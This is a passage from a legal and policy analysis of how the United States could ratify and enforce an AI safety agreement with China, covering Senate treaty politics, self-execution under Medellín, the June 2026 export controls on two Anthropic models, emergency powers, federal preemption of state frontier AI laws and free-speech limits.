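In the new Senate, Republicans could not attach a condition over united Democratic opposition, because adding one takes a majority. But they could withhold the 11 votes needed for final approval unless Democrats accepted the condition.

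### What senators have said about China and AI

The clearest support in the Senate for an AI agreement with China comes from Democrats. On 23 September 2026, the day before a planned summit between Trump and Xi, seventeen of them, led by Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, sent the president a letter. IANS's *US senators seek AI safety pact with China* (2026) reports that they wanted a formal agreement on how advanced models are developed, tested and used, with a way to verify compliance. They also asked Trump to consider a mutual pause in development and cited the verified US-Soviet arms agreements.

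The seventeen senators who signed are about a quarter of the number needed to approve a treaty, and none is a Republican. They asked for a formal agreement but did not say whether they would prefer a treaty or an agreement approved by both houses.

Senate Democrats have since chosen Chuck Schumer as the next majority leader despite a challenge from Van Hollen, according to ABC News' *Chuck Schumer elected Senate majority leader, staving off challenge from Van Hollen* (2026). In September, Schumer pressed Trump to restrict China's access to advanced US chips and chipmaking equipment. A senator can support both chip controls and a safety agreement, but if China demanded looser controls in return for limits on training, Democrats might well split.

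Chris Coons of Delaware is set to chair the Foreign Relations Committee. After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Coons joined the committee's other Democrats in a statement that called dialogue with China important but criticised Trump for failing to advance American objectives at the summit. Jeanne Shaheen, who helped win approval for New START, did not seek re-election and will leave the committee.

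Semafor asked several senators about the AI talks the administration was planning after the May visit, and their answers did not follow party lines. James Lankford, an Oklahoma Republican, supported talks on parameters "just so there is some kind of international agreement". Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the idea but wanted details. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, doubted China could be trusted and expected it to steal intellectual property.

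Other Republicans have focused on competition with China. In May 2026 Jim Banks of Indiana praised the administration's handling of security threats from advanced AI while urging attention to that competition, according to *Senator Banks calls for strong AI oversight* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). Tom Cotton of Arkansas had earlier asked the Commerce Department to stop the smuggling of US chips through Malaysia, according to *Senate measure would support limits on AI chip sales to China* (Roll Call, 2025). Neither position rules out a treaty, but both suggest that supporters would have to show it left China with no advantage.

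These statements are weak evidence of how senators would vote on a treaty. Most are about talks or a general agreement, and a senator who welcomes a discussion of AI risks could easily reject a ban on large training runs.

### Is two-thirds too high a threshold?

Nixon defends the two-thirds requirement by citing George Washington's warning against foreign entanglements. If a president has to persuade a supermajority that a commitment is worth what the country gives up, the United States should make fewer promises and take them more seriously. This argument has some force for AI because a badly designed limit could constrain law-abiding developers while others carried on in secret.

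McBride and Thierer (2025), in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties*, argue that authoritarian governments would break an AI agreement and use American restraint to catch up. They add that checking compliance could require deep access to models and data, which governments and companies would be unlikely to grant. They conclude that the United States should talk to other countries but accept no binding constraints. Their objection is strongest against an agreement with poor verification. The sample agreement provides for inspectors, but it is still uncertain whether inspections could detect enough cheating. Under the two-thirds rule, doubtful senators have the leverage to make supporters answer this objection before they commit the country.

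However, the threshold measures the breadth of political support, which is only loosely related to an agreement's quality. The disability convention required little of the United States and still fell five votes short. A high threshold also encourages presidents to use forms of agreement that avoid the Senate vote, and those may receive less scrutiny.

Critics object more fundamentally that a minority can block what most senators support, as 38 senators did in 2012. Because every state has two senators, that minority could represent an even smaller share of voters. The 17 least populous states have 34 senators, enough to block any treaty, but only about 7% of the US population by the 2020 census. This is an extreme case, since those states do not vote as a bloc. But if advanced AI is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues believe, a few senators could expose everyone to serious harm by refusing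 to support a treaty.

Defenders of the two-thirds rule can reply that a treaty may restrict future governments, so a narrow and perhaps temporary majority should not be able to make one alone. The minority's power to block also gives the majority a reason to bargain, and the Senate's vote on the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that bargaining can work. That bargaining took months, however, and an agreement meant to stop an imminent training run might be needed sooner.

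## Making an AI agreement enforceable in US law

Even if the United States ratified the sample agreement, a federal court might have no law to apply against a company that trained a model above the limit. Some treaty provisions are self-executing, meaning courts can apply them directly, but others have no effect in court until Congress passes implementing legislation. According to the Congressional Research Service's *International Law and Agreements*, a self-executing treaty has the same rank as a federal statute, above state law and below the Constitution.

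A congressional-executive agreement avoids much of this problem only if Congress writes the domestic rules into the approving statute.

### Medellín v. Texas

The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellín v. Texas* (2008). In 1993, Houston police arrested José Medellín, a Mexican national, for murder. They did not tell him that the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations gave him the right to have the Mexican consulate notified. A Texas court convicted him and sentenced him to death. He raised the convention only after his first appeal, which was too late under state rules.

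Mexico took the United States to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) over Medellín and other prisoners. In 2004 the ICJ ruled that the United States had violated the convention in 51 cases and had to review each conviction and sentence, regardless of state rules on late claims. President George W. Bush then stated in a memorandum that state courts would give effect to the judgment. The Texas Court of Criminal Appeals still dismissed Medellín's application.

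The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Texas. Nobody disputed that the ICJ's judgment bound the United States internationally, but the majority found no treaty provision that made it law in US courts. Under Article 94 of the United Nations Charter, each member "undertakes to comply" with ICJ decisions. The majority read this as a promise that governments would act later, not an instruction to judges. It also noted that the Charter's only remedy for non-compliance is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto.

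Under the majority's test in Medellín v. Texas, a court looks mainly at a treaty's text for signs that the president and the Senate meant it to have domestic effect, though no particular wording is required. If those signs are missing, the president cannot give the treaty domestic effect alone, because turning an international obligation into domestic law is Congress's job. Congress passed no such statute in Medellín's case, and Texas executed him in August 2008.

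Justice Breyer's dissent argued that the majority was looking for words that treaties rarely contain. Britain almost always needs a statute to carry out a treaty, while the Netherlands applies many treaties directly, so negotiators have little reason to specify what courts in any one country should do. Breyer listed 29 cases in which the Court had held or assumed that a treaty provision was self-executing. He preferred practical criteria, such as whether a provision sets definite standards, whether it concerns matters that courts normally handle, and whether enforcing it would require a new kind of lawsuit or cause a constitutional conflict.

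A training limit sets a definite standard because a judge can check whether a training run exceeded 10^24 operations. But enforcing it directly would probably require a new kind of lawsuit and raise constitutional disputes, so Breyer's approach might not make it self-executing either. The draft language also suggests a need for legislation. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, part of the sister version of the draft agreement, instructs governments to make rules by requiring each party to "prohibit and prevent" banned research by anyone in its jurisdiction.

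Negotiators could try to make the treaty self-executing by writing "no person shall train". The Senate might then declare that the treaty is not self-executing, as it did for most of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. Even a self-executing treaty does not usually let private parties sue, so a safety group could not count on being able to enforce the agreement against a developer that the government had chosen to ignore.

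### Crimes, spending and later statutes

Some parts of an AI treaty would need a statute, however clearly the treaty is worded. Under the Constitution, the Treasury can spend money only if Congress has appropriated it by law, so both houses must fund a licensing office. New crimes also need a statute. In *United States v. Hudson and Goodwin* (1812), the Supreme Court held that federal courts cannot punish conduct unless Congress has made it a crime and set the punishment. Lawyers generally assume that a treaty cannot create a crime by itself. The House therefore has a say over criminal penalties and funding even when the agreement is a treaty.

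A later statute can also override the agreement in US courts. A self-executing treaty and a federal statute have equal rank, so the more recent one prevails if they conflict. A self-executing treaty limit on AI training could override an older law requiring the Pentagon to build a particular model, but a defence bill passed the following year could revive the project. Courts try to read a statute consistently with a treaty, but they follow the later statute if the two clearly conflict.

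In 1986, the International Court of Justice ruled that US support for the Contra rebels in Nicaragua was unlawful, but Congress approved more funding anyway. A federal appeals court rejected a lawsuit that relied on the UN Charter, because a treaty could not override a later statute. This rule lets voters change course through an ordinary election. Congress could likewise repeal a statute implementing an AI agreement, so the other parties would depend on continued support in Congress.

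Most of the sample agreement's duties would need new legislation:

| Duty | What the executive could do without a new statute | What Congress would have to add |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Report AI incidents | Share information that agencies already hold | A duty on companies to report, with penalties and protection for trade secrets |
| 2. License or ban large training runs | Halt most of the government's own runs and restrict some exports | A ban or licensing system, an agency to run it, funding and penalties |
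| 3. Keep research and weights unpublished | Keep the government's own research secret and restrict some transfers abroad | A publication ban that can survive a free-speech challenge |
| 4. Admit inspectors | Open federal sites | A power to enter private data centres |
| 5. Accept new thresholds | Apply them to the government's own runs | A procedure for turning each change into a US rule |

### What the June 2026 export controls showed

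A president who could not get a new statute might rely on existing ones. The best evidence of how far they reach is a Commerce Department order of 12 June 2026, which required a licence before any foreign national could use Anthropic's two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign staff. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone within hours because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality.

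The government worried that users could bypass the safeguards against cyberattacks, but Anthropic described the weakness as narrow. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

The department acted through an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a single company without public rulemaking. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), it had used such letters fairly regularly for chip sales to particular Chinese customers, but never this broadly. About two weeks later it exempted a list of organisations and Anthropic's foreign employees (Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Soon afterwards it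 withdrew the controls completely (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)).

The legal basis was doubtful. Under the export regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as an export. But someone who prompts a model receives only an answer, not the model's weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it a considerable stretch to treat this as a release. The government's best reply is that a rival can train its own model on a large number of such answers, which is known as distillation. Rozenshtein finds the government's authority clearest for the weights themselves and much less clear for remote use. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted existing law covered it.

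The larger problem for the sample agreement is that the order restricted the use of finished models, not training. Anthropic could have continued to train larger models with staff who were US citizens or permanent residents. The regulations also exempt software that is already widely available, so they are a poor tool for keeping model weights unpublished.

Informal pressure from the government might also persuade a few large companies to stay below a threshold. The administration reportedly completed a framework for frontier developers in August 2026 without publishing it, and the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls the framework voluntary "in name only". But China would have trouble relying on a limit whose legal basis it could not read.

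### Emergency powers and defence production

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 applies when the president declares an emergency over an unusual threat that arises mainly abroad. It lets the president block transactions involving property in which a foreign country or national has any interest. A president might use it to stop a US cloud company from renting chips to a foreign lab. Using it to stop a US developer's training run would be harder. The government could cite the developer's foreign shareholders as the foreign interest, but it would still have to show that the threat came mainly from abroad.

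IEEPA also exempts "informational materials", which protects the exchange of publications and similar works with foreigners. Research papers probably qualify. A company that sued over the Anthropic order on 23 June argued that the models and their outputs qualify too. If courts agreed, IEEPA would be of little use for duty 3.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government give defence orders priority and collect information about industry. President Biden relied on it in a 2023 executive order that required reports from developers of the largest models. President Trump rescinded the order within hours of returning to office (Loesel 2026, *Washington Doesn’t Need Beijing’s AI Playbook*). A future president could try using the act again for duty 1, but it is a weak basis for a training ban because Congress designed it to secure production for national defence. The act's main powers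 also expire unless Congress renews them.

### How courts would read the old statutes

Judges have become less willing to find large new powers in old laws. Under the major questions doctrine, the executive needs clear authorisation from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended courts' 40-year practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable readings of ambiguous statutes. A court would now decide for itself whether the export-control statute covers remote access to a model. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, which would be important for a compute threshold.

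The U.S. Supreme Court most recently ruled on emergency powers in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). President Trump had used IEEPA to impose tariffs on imports from all trading partners, and the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026). The Court held 6–3 that a power to "regulate" importation does not include a power to impose tariffs.

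Only three of the six justices relied on the major questions doctrine. They wrote that it has no exception for emergency statutes and that it applied even though the tariffs affected foreign affairs. The other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. The Regulatory Review concludes that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous". This may matter little for a training ban, because all six justices expected Congress to grant an extraordinary power expressly, and none of these three statutes mentions limits on AI training.

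The ruling leaves open some uses of IEEPA for AI. Tariffs are a form of taxation, which the Constitution assigns to Congress, while IEEPA expressly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" certain foreign transactions. An order that stopped foreign labs from renting US computing power would therefore be more likely to survive a court challenge than the tariffs were.

Mark and Scher (2025) argue in *Governing AI R&D* that an AI licensing system needs new legislation, partly because of the major questions doctrine. Scher also co-wrote the draft agreement. They suggest that emergency powers might allow restrictions on dangerous AI in a true emergency, but the tariff ruling five months later makes relying on those powers riskier. Existing statutes might support a temporary measure against foreign access, but a lasting domestic ban under them would probably fail in court.

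### When an international body changes the rule

Even a well-drafted statute could fall behind duty 5, because the technical body would change the thresholds after Congress had voted. The closest precedent is *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency*, a 2006 decision of the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit.

The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer, banned developed countries from producing or consuming the pesticide methyl bromide from 2005, except for "critical uses" agreed by the parties. In March 2004 the parties allowed the United States 8,942 tonnes for such uses. Of this, 7,659 tonnes could come from new production or imports, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. The parties also decided that each country should take its available stocks into account when authorising new production.

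The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) authorised the full 7,659 tonnes without subtracting the stockpile, which seems to have been at least as large as the US allowance. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, sued. Its expert estimated that the new production and imports would cause more than 10 deaths and 2,000 nonfatal skin cancers.

The court held that the parties' decisions were political commitments that US courts could not enforce. NRDC had a reasonable argument for enforcing them, since the Clean Air Act allowed exemptions only if they were consistent with the Protocol, and the Protocol left the details to later meetings. But the court reasoned that if the decisions were enforceable, Congress would have handed lawmaking power to an international body, or allowed others to amend a treaty without the president and the Senate. It compared the case to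 a fuel-saving treaty whose parties later agree on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, an agreement that nobody would think had changed US law.

The court interpreted the statute in a way that avoided deciding whether such a delegation would be unconstitutional. Judge Edwards wrote a narrower separate opinion, emphasising that the decisions filled a gap in the Protocol rather than interpreting its terms.

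Congress's general definition of the Protocol included "adjustments", which are changes that the parties can make without a new ratification. Both sides agreed that the 2004 decisions were not adjustments, so the court did not have to decide whether adjustments bind the EPA. But for the methyl bromide phase-out, Congress used the schedule in effect on 21 October 1998, so later changes to the schedule would not automatically alter Congress's instructions to the EPA.

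### Lowering the limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP

Suppose the technical body lowers the ban threshold from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP while a US developer is preparing a run of 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The planned run is half the old limit but five times the new one. The change also affects much smaller facilities, since at the computing speed Scher and colleagues assumed, a cluster of 16 H100 chips would reach the new limit in about 72 days, compared with two years for the old one.

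The United States now has an international obligation to stop the run. Whether it can do so depends on what Congress wrote beforehand:

- **"No person may train a model above 10^24 FLOP."** The run is still lawful. Congress has to amend the statute, and the United States is in breach if the run goes ahead first.
- **"No person may exceed the agreement's limit as in effect on 1 January 2028."** The result is the same if the change comes after that date.
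- **"No person may exceed the agreement's limit, including any later change by the technical body."** These words cover the run. But the developer could argue that Congress had unconstitutionally delegated lawmaking power, and a court could not easily avoid the question by finding the statute ambiguous.
- **"The Secretary of Commerce may adopt a change by the technical body, down to 10^22 FLOP."** The agency can stop the run once it has issued its own rule. This is the safest option, because a US official makes the decision within limits set by Congress.

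For the last version, Congress would have to give the secretary standards for the decision, such as evidence that smaller runs now produce dangerous capabilities. It would also have to set a deadline and allow a rule to take effect before the usual public comment period, since Mark and Scher warn that normal rulemaking may be too slow for AI. The statute should specify what happens to runs already under way, and penalties should apply only after the government publishes the new limit.

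Congress might also want time to object. In *Medellín*, Justice Stevens suggested making international judgments enforceable after a waiting period, and cited a 120-day wait for fishery agreements. A 120-day wait would be too long for the draft agreement's emergency thresholds, which can lapse after 30 days. Congress could let the rule take effect at once and keep the option of a fast vote to cancel it, but the president could veto the cancellation.

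If the secretary can refuse a change, the United States can't guarantee that it will perform duty 5. But if the secretary must accept every change, the developer can argue that the international body is really making the law. Congress could reduce this conflict by requiring the secretary to adopt any change within a narrow range unless there is a specific reason to refuse. The negotiators could also give each party a short period to object before a new threshold binds it.

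## State AI laws and the limits of the treaty power

A federal statute implementing the sample agreement would cover a field that some states already regulate. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws regulating developers of frontier AI (the most advanced models), but Congress has not. Other governments would negotiate only with the federal government, but under international law the United States is responsible for what its states do. When Texas refused to review José Medellín's conviction, for example, the United States was in breach of international law. Canada's treaty partners face a similar problem with its provinces.

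The federal government can usually override a state law that interferes with an international agreement, but it cannot order state officials to help implement it.

### Missouri v. Holland

The Constitution gives Congress a list of powers and leaves the rest to the states. In 1913 Congress restricted the hunting of migratory birds, but lower federal courts struck down the restrictions. According to Lofgren's *Missouri v. Holland*, the judges thought Congress had exceeded its power over commerce and intruded on the states. In 1916 the United States made a treaty with Great Britain to protect birds that migrated between the United States and Canada. Congress passed a law in 1918 to carry out the treaty, and Missouri sued to stop a federal game warden from enforcing it.

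In *Missouri v. Holland* (1920), Missouri argued before the U.S. Supreme Court that Congress could not use a treaty to gain a power the Constitution had withheld. Otherwise, it warned, the president and the Senate could control state elections or force a state to admit opium. The federal government replied that the Constitution gave it the whole treaty power and barred the states from making treaties, so the Tenth Amendment, which reserves to the states the powers not given to the federal government, was irrelevant.

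The Court ruled 7–2 for the federal government, holding that the treaty was valid and that the statute was a necessary and proper means of carrying it out. Congress can therefore sometimes implement a treaty with a law it could not otherwise pass. A treaty still cannot override the Constitution's express prohibitions, such as the ban on laws abridging free speech, so Missouri's fear of unlimited power was exaggerated.

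### Bond v. United States

Nearly a century later, another case gave the Court a chance to reconsider. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, spread toxic chemicals on her friend's car door, mailbox and doorknob after discovering that her husband had fathered a child with the friend. The friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Chief Justice Roberts called the attack "an amateur attempt by a jilted wife to injure her husband's lover", as quoted in ABA Journal's *Romantic-rival injury attempt isn't covered by federal chemical-weapons law, SCOTUS says*. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under the statute that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention, and she was sentenced to six years in prison.

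In *Bond v. United States* (2014), all nine justices of the U.S. Supreme Court agreed to reverse the conviction, six of them without reconsidering *Holland*. As *Supreme Court Limits Holding in Bond, Not Reaching Constitutional Treaty Implementation Authority* (Bettauer, 2014) explains, the statute's words seemed to cover Bond's conduct, but the majority presumed that Congress did not mean to take over the policing of local crime from the states. Under this clear-statement rule, Congress must show clearly that it wants a law to reach purely local crimes.

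The other three justices thought the statute did cover Bond, so they had to consider the Constitution. Justice Scalia, joined by Justice Thomas, argued that the power to make a treaty does not include the power to pass whatever laws the treaty requires. Thomas, joined by Scalia and Justice Alito, would have limited treaties themselves to matters of international intercourse, meaning dealings between nations. Human Rights First's *The Supreme Court Issues Its Decision in Bond* warned that this test could invalidate human rights treaties, which mostly concern how a country treats its own people.

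*Holland* is still good law, and Dodge (2014) stresses in *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* that few justices wanted to narrow it. But Justices Kennedy, Ginsburg and Breyer, half of the *Bond* majority, have since left the Court, so a government lawyer would be unwise to rely on *Holland* alone to defend an AI statute.

*Bond* also affects how Congress should draft the statute. A ban on training above a stated number of operations would clearly apply even to a single developer with a rack of chips. A crime of "causing a serious AI incident" is riskier, because if prosecutors used it against someone who had cheated a neighbour with a cloned voice, a court might well read the statute narrowly, as the Supreme Court did in *Bond*.

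### Does an AI agreement need Holland?

Congress could probably implement most of the sample agreement under its power over interstate and foreign commerce, which courts now read much more broadly than they did in 1913. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court held that Congress could ban marijuana that patients grew at home for their own use, because all such growing combined could affect the national market. Commercial AI training is an easier case because developers buy chips made in Taiwan, rent computing power across state lines and sell access to their models around the world.

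The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, already takes this approach and does not depend on a treaty. It covers developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The bill would let the secretary of commerce suspend development of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk.

*Holland* might still help with duty 3, which keeps specified research unpublished. The Supreme Court has refused to treat carrying a gun near a school as commerce, and a professor who explains a banned training method in a lecture is not obviously engaged in commerce either. If the First Amendment allowed the restriction, the treaty power might be the best constitutional basis for it. A university that trains a large model but never sells it is more like the home growers in *Raich*, so Congress could probably regulate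 the training under the commerce power alone.

The government should rely on both the treaty power and the commerce power where it can. In *Bond* it defended the statute only under the treaty power, and the Congressional Research Service's *Bond v. United States* (2014) notes that the commerce question was not before the Court.

### Which agreements override state law

Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a federal statute or a self-executing treaty overrides, or "preempts", conflicting state law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, but courts will also set aside a state law that makes it impossible to obey federal law or that obstructs that law's purpose.

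*Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000) applied this principle to foreign policy. Massachusetts had restricted state agencies' purchases from companies that did business with Burma, then under military rule. Three months later Congress passed its own sanctions, which the president could lift or tighten as Burma's conduct changed. Congress did not address state sanctions, but the Court unanimously set the Massachusetts law aside, reasoning that the president could not bargain effectively with Burma if a state kept its own penalties.

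A congressional-executive agreement could have the same effect. Suppose Congress let the president relax the training limits in return for concessions from China. A state's permanent ban on large training runs would weaken that offer, so a court might set the ban aside even if the federal statute did not mention state law.

The effect of a sole executive agreement is less certain. *American Insurance Association v. Garamendi* (2003) concerned a California law meant to help Holocaust survivors and victims' heirs by making insurers disclose policies they had sold in Europe between 1920 and 1945. President Clinton had agreed with Germany that a German foundation would handle such claims. The agreement did not expressly override state law, but the Court ruled 5–4 that the California law interfered with the president's policy.

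A president might cite *Garamendi* against state AI laws because they rely on disclosure, as the California law in that case did. But in *Medellín* the Court tied such cases to a long practice, accepted by Congress, of settling claims with foreign governments. AI agreements have no comparable history. A non-binding instrument, which the US-China incident channel appears to be, would be an even weaker basis for displacing state law.

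Congress can also decide who may enforce the override. Under the statute that approved the World Trade Organization agreements, only the federal government can sue to invalidate a state law for conflicting with them. The same rule in an AI statute would protect states from such lawsuits by companies, but other countries would have to trust the federal government to sue when necessary.

### Why Washington cannot give orders to state officials

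In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that made local law-enforcement chiefs run background checks on handgun buyers. Congress may not commandeer state officials by ordering them to carry out a federal programme. *Murphy v. National Collegiate Athletic Association* (2018) applied the rule to a federal law that stopped states from legalising sports betting. Congress can override state law only by regulating private parties, for example by giving companies a right to be free of certain state rules.

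The Supreme Court has not decided whether a treaty could let Congress order state officials to carry out federal law, which *Printz* otherwise forbids. The government could rely on *Holland* to argue that a treaty could, but the argument seems weak because *Holland* concerned the subjects Congress may regulate, while *Printz* limits the means it may use.

This matters most for duties 1 and 4. California's law requires developers to send incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Congress probably could not order that office to investigate incidents for an international body, or make state police accompany foreign inspectors. *Printz* left open whether Congress can require states merely to hand over information. Making companies report directly to a federal agency and sending federal officers with the inspectors would be safer.

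States could still volunteer to help, and Congress could pay them to do so. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opt in would receive companies' reports and could enforce some of the penalties.

States that train AI themselves would not be exempt, because Congress can apply a general rule to states and private parties alike. A state university's data centre, for example, would be subject to the same training limit as a company's.

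### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that all three define frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, although New York also requires more than $100 million in computing costs. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

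The laws require these developers to publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports and report critical safety incidents. They apply regardless of where a developer is based, as long as people in the state can use its models, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the shared template has effectively become a national standard.

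The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the state laws, so no new model could lawfully become large enough for those laws to cover. Unless the state legislatures lowered their thresholds, the laws would mainly govern large models that existed before the agreement.

| Duty | What the state laws could contribute | Possible conflict |
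|---|---|---|
| 1. Report incidents | Reports that companies already have to make | Different definitions and deadlines |
| 2. License or ban large training runs | Very little, because the laws regulate disclosure and not permission to train | A future state ban on runs that the agreement permits |
| 3. Keep research and weights unpublished | Disclosure of how developers secure their weights | Public reports that reveal restricted research |
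| 4. Admit inspectors | Experience with outside audits in Illinois | A future state law that bars foreign inspectors |
| 5. Accept new thresholds | Nothing automatic | State thresholds that stay fixed when the agreement's change |

The conflict over duty 3 looks manageable. California lets developers redact their published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law, so a developer could omit restricted research without breaking state law.

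Of the three states, only Illinois requires independent audits, which begin in 2028. But no Illinois agency has an explicit right to see the unredacted reports (DLA Piper, 2026), so the state could not simply pass them to an international inspectorate. Congress would have to give federal officials access.

According to Davis Wright Tremaine, all three laws let developers comply by meeting designated standards that are substantially equivalent. If states accepted a federal report made under the agreement, a developer could file once instead of several times, and the agreement would not have to override any state law. Each state would still have to decide that the federal rule was good enough.

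Stricter state rules are harder to deal with. Congress could make the agreement's limits a floor, which would let states ban smaller training runs or demand more frequent audits. It could also make them a ceiling, which would give companies one set of rules and let the president negotiate changes more easily. A rival country worried about American cheating would probably prefer the floor. If Congress did not choose, courts would have to decide whether each stricter state law obstructed the agreement.

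### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

By early December 2026, no federal measure had overridden any of the three frontier laws. In 2025 the Senate rejected a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws by 99–1, according to ML Strategies' *AI Policy and Semiconductor Outlook* (2026). President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also bars states whose AI rules the administration considers "onerous" from receiving certain federal broadband funds, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

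In the memorandum creating the task force, the attorney general complained of a "patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" (Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026)). Such a patchwork burdens companies, especially small ones. But an executive order does not override state law by itself, as Manatt's *The Coming AI Preemption War* explains. The government has to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal law, or persuade Congress to pass a new federal law.

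In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and the Justice Department joined the case. The department's complaint relied on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law*. That argument would not obviously work against a law on reporting AI accidents. Colorado replaced its law in May, before any court had ruled, so the lawsuit tested very little.

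On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement lacks the force of law, so this one would mostly be useful as an argument in court.

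Congress has the power to override state AI laws but has not agreed on how to use it. In June, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a draft that would have restricted state AI laws for three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) found that the draft could have displaced all three state frontier laws. Obernolte and Trahan's later FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in catastrophic-risk transparency, independent auditing and incident reporting. Trahan's office named the three state laws as targets, but states could argue from the word "new" that their existing rules would survive.

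House committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On 19 November Trahan called for the FRONTIER Act to set a minimum standard that would leave more protective state laws in force. That version will have better prospects once Democrats control the House in January, but it would still need the president's signature. Courts or regulators would also have to decide which state laws are more protective.

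Supporters of state regulation can fairly say that without the states, the United States would have no frontier safety laws. State laws would also remain in force if a later Congress repealed the federal statute.

### States' own agreements with foreign governments

A state might pursue international cooperation without waiting for the federal government. The Constitution's Compact Clause requires a state to get Congress's consent for an agreement with a foreign power. Since *Virginia v. Tennessee* (1893), however, courts have interpreted the clause narrowly, applying it mainly to agreements that would increase a state's power at the federal government's expense.

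In 2019 the Trump administration sued California over an agreement with Quebec that linked their carbon markets. A federal judge upheld the agreement the following year, partly because it created no joint regulator and California could change its own rules or leave. California could probably agree to exchange AI incident reports with Britain on similar terms. A binding promise to China to limit AI training in California would be much harder to defend, since it would look like a treaty, which states may not make, and could interfere with federal policy.

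### Federalism understandings

When the Senate approves a treaty on matters the states usually regulate, it often attaches an understanding about their role. Under its 1992 resolution on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a typical example, the federal government would carry out the covenant where it had jurisdiction, and state and local governments would do so elsewhere, supported by appropriate federal measures. This understanding divides the work within the United States but does not excuse a failure by either level of government. The Council of Europe's AI convention includes a federal clause in its own text to address the issue.

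The Senate went further in 2006, when it approved the UN Convention against Corruption with a federalism reservation. The United States explained that federal and state law might both fall short of the convention's requirements in rare cases of purely local crime. The reservation reduced US obligations, though probably not by much.

For the sample agreement, an understanding like the covenant's would do little harm to incident reporting, because states already collect some of the reports. A reservation for "purely local" training runs would be a mistake. The commerce power covers almost any run large enough to matter, so the United States would gain little from the exemption, and China could reasonably suspect that it was intended as a loophole.

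## Free-speech limits on banning AI models and research publication

Even when carrying out a treaty, Congress must obey the Bill of Rights, including the First Amendment, which forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech". Anyone challenging the sample agreement in court would probably use the First Amendment against duty 3, which bars publication of certain research and model weights, and perhaps against the training limits in duty 2.

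### Why a treaty cannot authorise censorship

The leading case is *Reid v. Covert* (1957). Clarice Covert killed her husband, a US Air Force sergeant, at an airbase in England, and an American military court convicted her without a jury. An executive agreement with Britain allowed such trials, and the government argued that Congress could authorise them to carry out the agreement. The US Supreme Court ruled the trial unconstitutional. Justice Black wrote that no agreement with a foreign nation can free Congress, or any other branch of government, from the Constitution's restraints. He added that if the country could no longer meet its foreign commitments within those restraints, it could amend the Constitution.

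Black's opinion had the support of only four justices, but a majority of the U.S. Supreme Court adopted the principle in *Boos v. Barry* (1988). A District of Columbia law banned signs within 500 feet of an embassy if they tended to bring the foreign government into "public odium" or "public disrepute". Protesters wanted to carry signs such as "RELEASE SAKHAROV" outside the Soviet embassy. The government defended the ban by citing its duty under the 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations to protect the dignity of foreign missions.

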